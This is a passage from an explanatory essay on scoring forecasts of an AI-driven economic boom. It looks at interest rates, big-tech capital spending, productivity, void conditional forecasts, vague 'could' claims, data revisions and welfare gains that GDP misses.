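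The simple theory implies that investors reacted to better AI by expecting less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have cut expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Thirty releases would cut it by about 1.5 points, which is most of the normal growth in consumption per person. That is hard to believe, so the simple theory is probably missing something.

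Caleb Maresca's model suggests how AI could speed up growth while lowering interest rates. If the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares, the people who buy safe bonds may expect to be poorer and so save more. In the model, the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Chow and colleagues had already listed other reasons faster growth might not raise interest rates. Greater uncertainty makes people save more, and new products can keep extra spending valuable even to the rich.

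Low real interest rates are therefore weak evidence against a boom. Very high rates would be stronger evidence for one, but a scorer would first have to rule out fears about government debt as the cause. If theorists can't agree on which way a boom should move an indicator, its likelihood ratio is close to one.

### Investment

Companies that expect a boom should be building for it, and they are. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

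| Year | Capital spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. The shares are approximate because the companies also build abroad. Wachter and Wachter reason that spending on this scale would risk bankruptcy unless the companies expected matching profits. They calculate that the spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level, which would add 5 points to US GDP by 2030.

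Their range extends to 58 points, but the higher figures assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two later years. They chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty. Only the 5-point figure comes fairly directly from what companies are spending, and it amounts to a little over one point of extra growth a year.

Companies can also be wrong together. The telecommunications boom ended in a crash, although the cables stayed in the ground. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that over-optimistic share prices can finance equipment that permanently raises what the economy can produce, even if the prices later fall. High investment is likely before both a boom and a disappointment. If the chance of investment reaching these levels was 90 percent before a boom and 45 percent before a disappointment, the likelihood ratio is two, which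 would raise a 20 percent probability of a boom to 33 percent. But much of this spending was already public when MacAskill and Moll agreed on their odds in August 2026, so this update does not apply to their 20 percent.

Future spending can still surprise people. Wachter and Wachter quote Amodei as expecting industry-wide infrastructure spending of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". If "multiple" means at least two, the five companies would have to raise their spending by about 35 percent a year after 2027 to reach that level on their own by 2029. This forecast can be checked against company accounts years before most claims about growth can be tested. A miss would lower the chance of a boom by 2033 more than a hit would raise it, because a boom is hard to imagine without the computers to run it.

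### Productivity outside the technology sector

If bottlenecks hold growth back, productivity gains in the slowest sectors would be the most telling. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in nonfarm business but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America. Factories can have a bad quarter for many reasons, so one quarter isn't enough to judge by. But if productivity in manufacturing, construction and health care all grew by 5 percent a year for two or three years, people who expect ordinary growth would struggle to explain it. Such a run might be six times as likely before a boom as otherwise, which would raise an estimated 20 percent chance of a boom to 60 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* is a sensible official source to name in advance for these figures.

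Construction may give little warning, since a boom that depended on robots might reach it only a year or two before showing up in GDP. Investment gives earlier warning, but it can rise for many other reasons.

AI Frontiers proposes three further signs, and in May 2026 it found little movement in any of them.

| Sign | Why it would favour fast growth | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay gaps between occupations shrink | AI is doing hard jobs as well as easy ones | Labour shortages in low-paid work |
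| Health care and other regulated sectors adopt AI quickly | Rules and liability are not holding companies back | Employers buying tools that staff rarely use |
| Patents per research dollar rise | AI is speeding up discovery | AI making patents cheaper to write |

The last of these has lost value since AI became good at writing. Success rates in clinical trials, which AI Frontiers also mentions, are a better measure of research because a drug has to work in patients, though trials take years.

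### Conditions that fail

Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how likely explosive growth is once AI automates most tasks. If AI never does, neither forecast has been tested, and the scorer should record both as void rather than count ordinary growth as a win for Clancy.

Void forecasts are easy to abuse, as the International Energy Agency's defence of its solar scenarios showed. Someone other than the forecaster should therefore judge whether the condition held. The forecaster should also give a probability for the condition itself, which can be scored whether or not it holds. Economists in Karger's survey gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance on average. If the panel decides that progress was rapid, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.74, and if not, 0.02. Forecasters whose conditional forecasts are repeatedly void because they expected conditions that never arrived will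 at least have a poor record on the conditions.

### "Could" statements

Karger and colleagues cite Amodei's 2025 suggestion that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. "Could" is compatible with any outcome, which helps the forecaster because admirers can assign it a probability after the fact. If unemployment passes 10 percent, an admirer will read the remark as at least a 50 percent chance, for a Brier score of 0.25 or lower. If it doesn't, the admirer will read it as a 5 percent chance, for a score of 0.0025. No single probability could score that well in both cases.

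When a forecaster won't give a probability, a scorer can score the statement as if it had said 5, 20 and 50 percent, and report all three results. If two forecasters rank the same way at all three, the missing probability doesn't affect the comparison. If the ranking changes, nobody should claim that either was right. This method also works for economists who write that rapid growth "could" follow from AI but is unlikely.

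### Data that change

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026. By November, 24/7 Wall St. listed growth for that quarter as 2.1 percent. A forecaster who had given growth above 2 percent a 30 percent chance would have a Brier score of 0.09 based on the first figure and 0.49 based on the later one.

To settle a bet despite data revisions, the parties can name one release and refuse to reopen the result, as those in the 2026 bet did. The latest data are better for judging who understood the economy, because they include information that the first estimates lacked. A scorer can calculate the result both ways and declare a tie if the winners differ. Revisions matter less over long periods, since a 0.7-point revision to one quarter's annualized rate changes a ten-year average by less than 0.02 points.

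### Benefits that GDP misses

A forecaster who predicted that people would be better off may have been scored on GDP, which leaves out most of the value of free digital services. *gdp per capita in 2050*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study that found a correlation of 0.96 across countries between GDP per person and a broader measure of welfare that includes life expectancy, leisure and inequality. This supports using GDP to compare rich and poor countries, where incomes differ many times over, but it is much weaker evidence that GDP would capture a welfare gain of a few percent within one country over ten years.

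Economists can estimate the missing value by offering people money to go without a free service for a month. Suppose 200 million Americans would each want $50 a month to give up chatbots. The benefit would be worth $120 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of GDP. If it built up over five years, it would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. An omission of that size could matter in testing Acemoglu's limit of 0.07 percent a year, but it would barely affect a dispute between forecasts of 2.5 and 4 percent.

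If GDP were forecast to grow 15 percent but grew only 3 percent, benefits not counted in GDP could not make up the difference. They would have to grow by about $3.6 trillion in one year, or roughly $13,000 for every American adult. People may one day value AI that highly, but they would probably also be paying for much of it by then, and GDP would count what they paid.

A forecaster who cares about welfare can add a second measure in advance. In a bet that Caplan describes, Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders did something similar by adding world energy use to world output. Energy use is a useful check on GDP because statisticians can measure it in physical units, without adjusting for prices. But like GDP, it would miss free chatbots, and more efficient machines could hold it down during a boom. For free services, an annual survey with the same payment question each time would be a better second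 measure, if both sides accept the wording before they see the answers.
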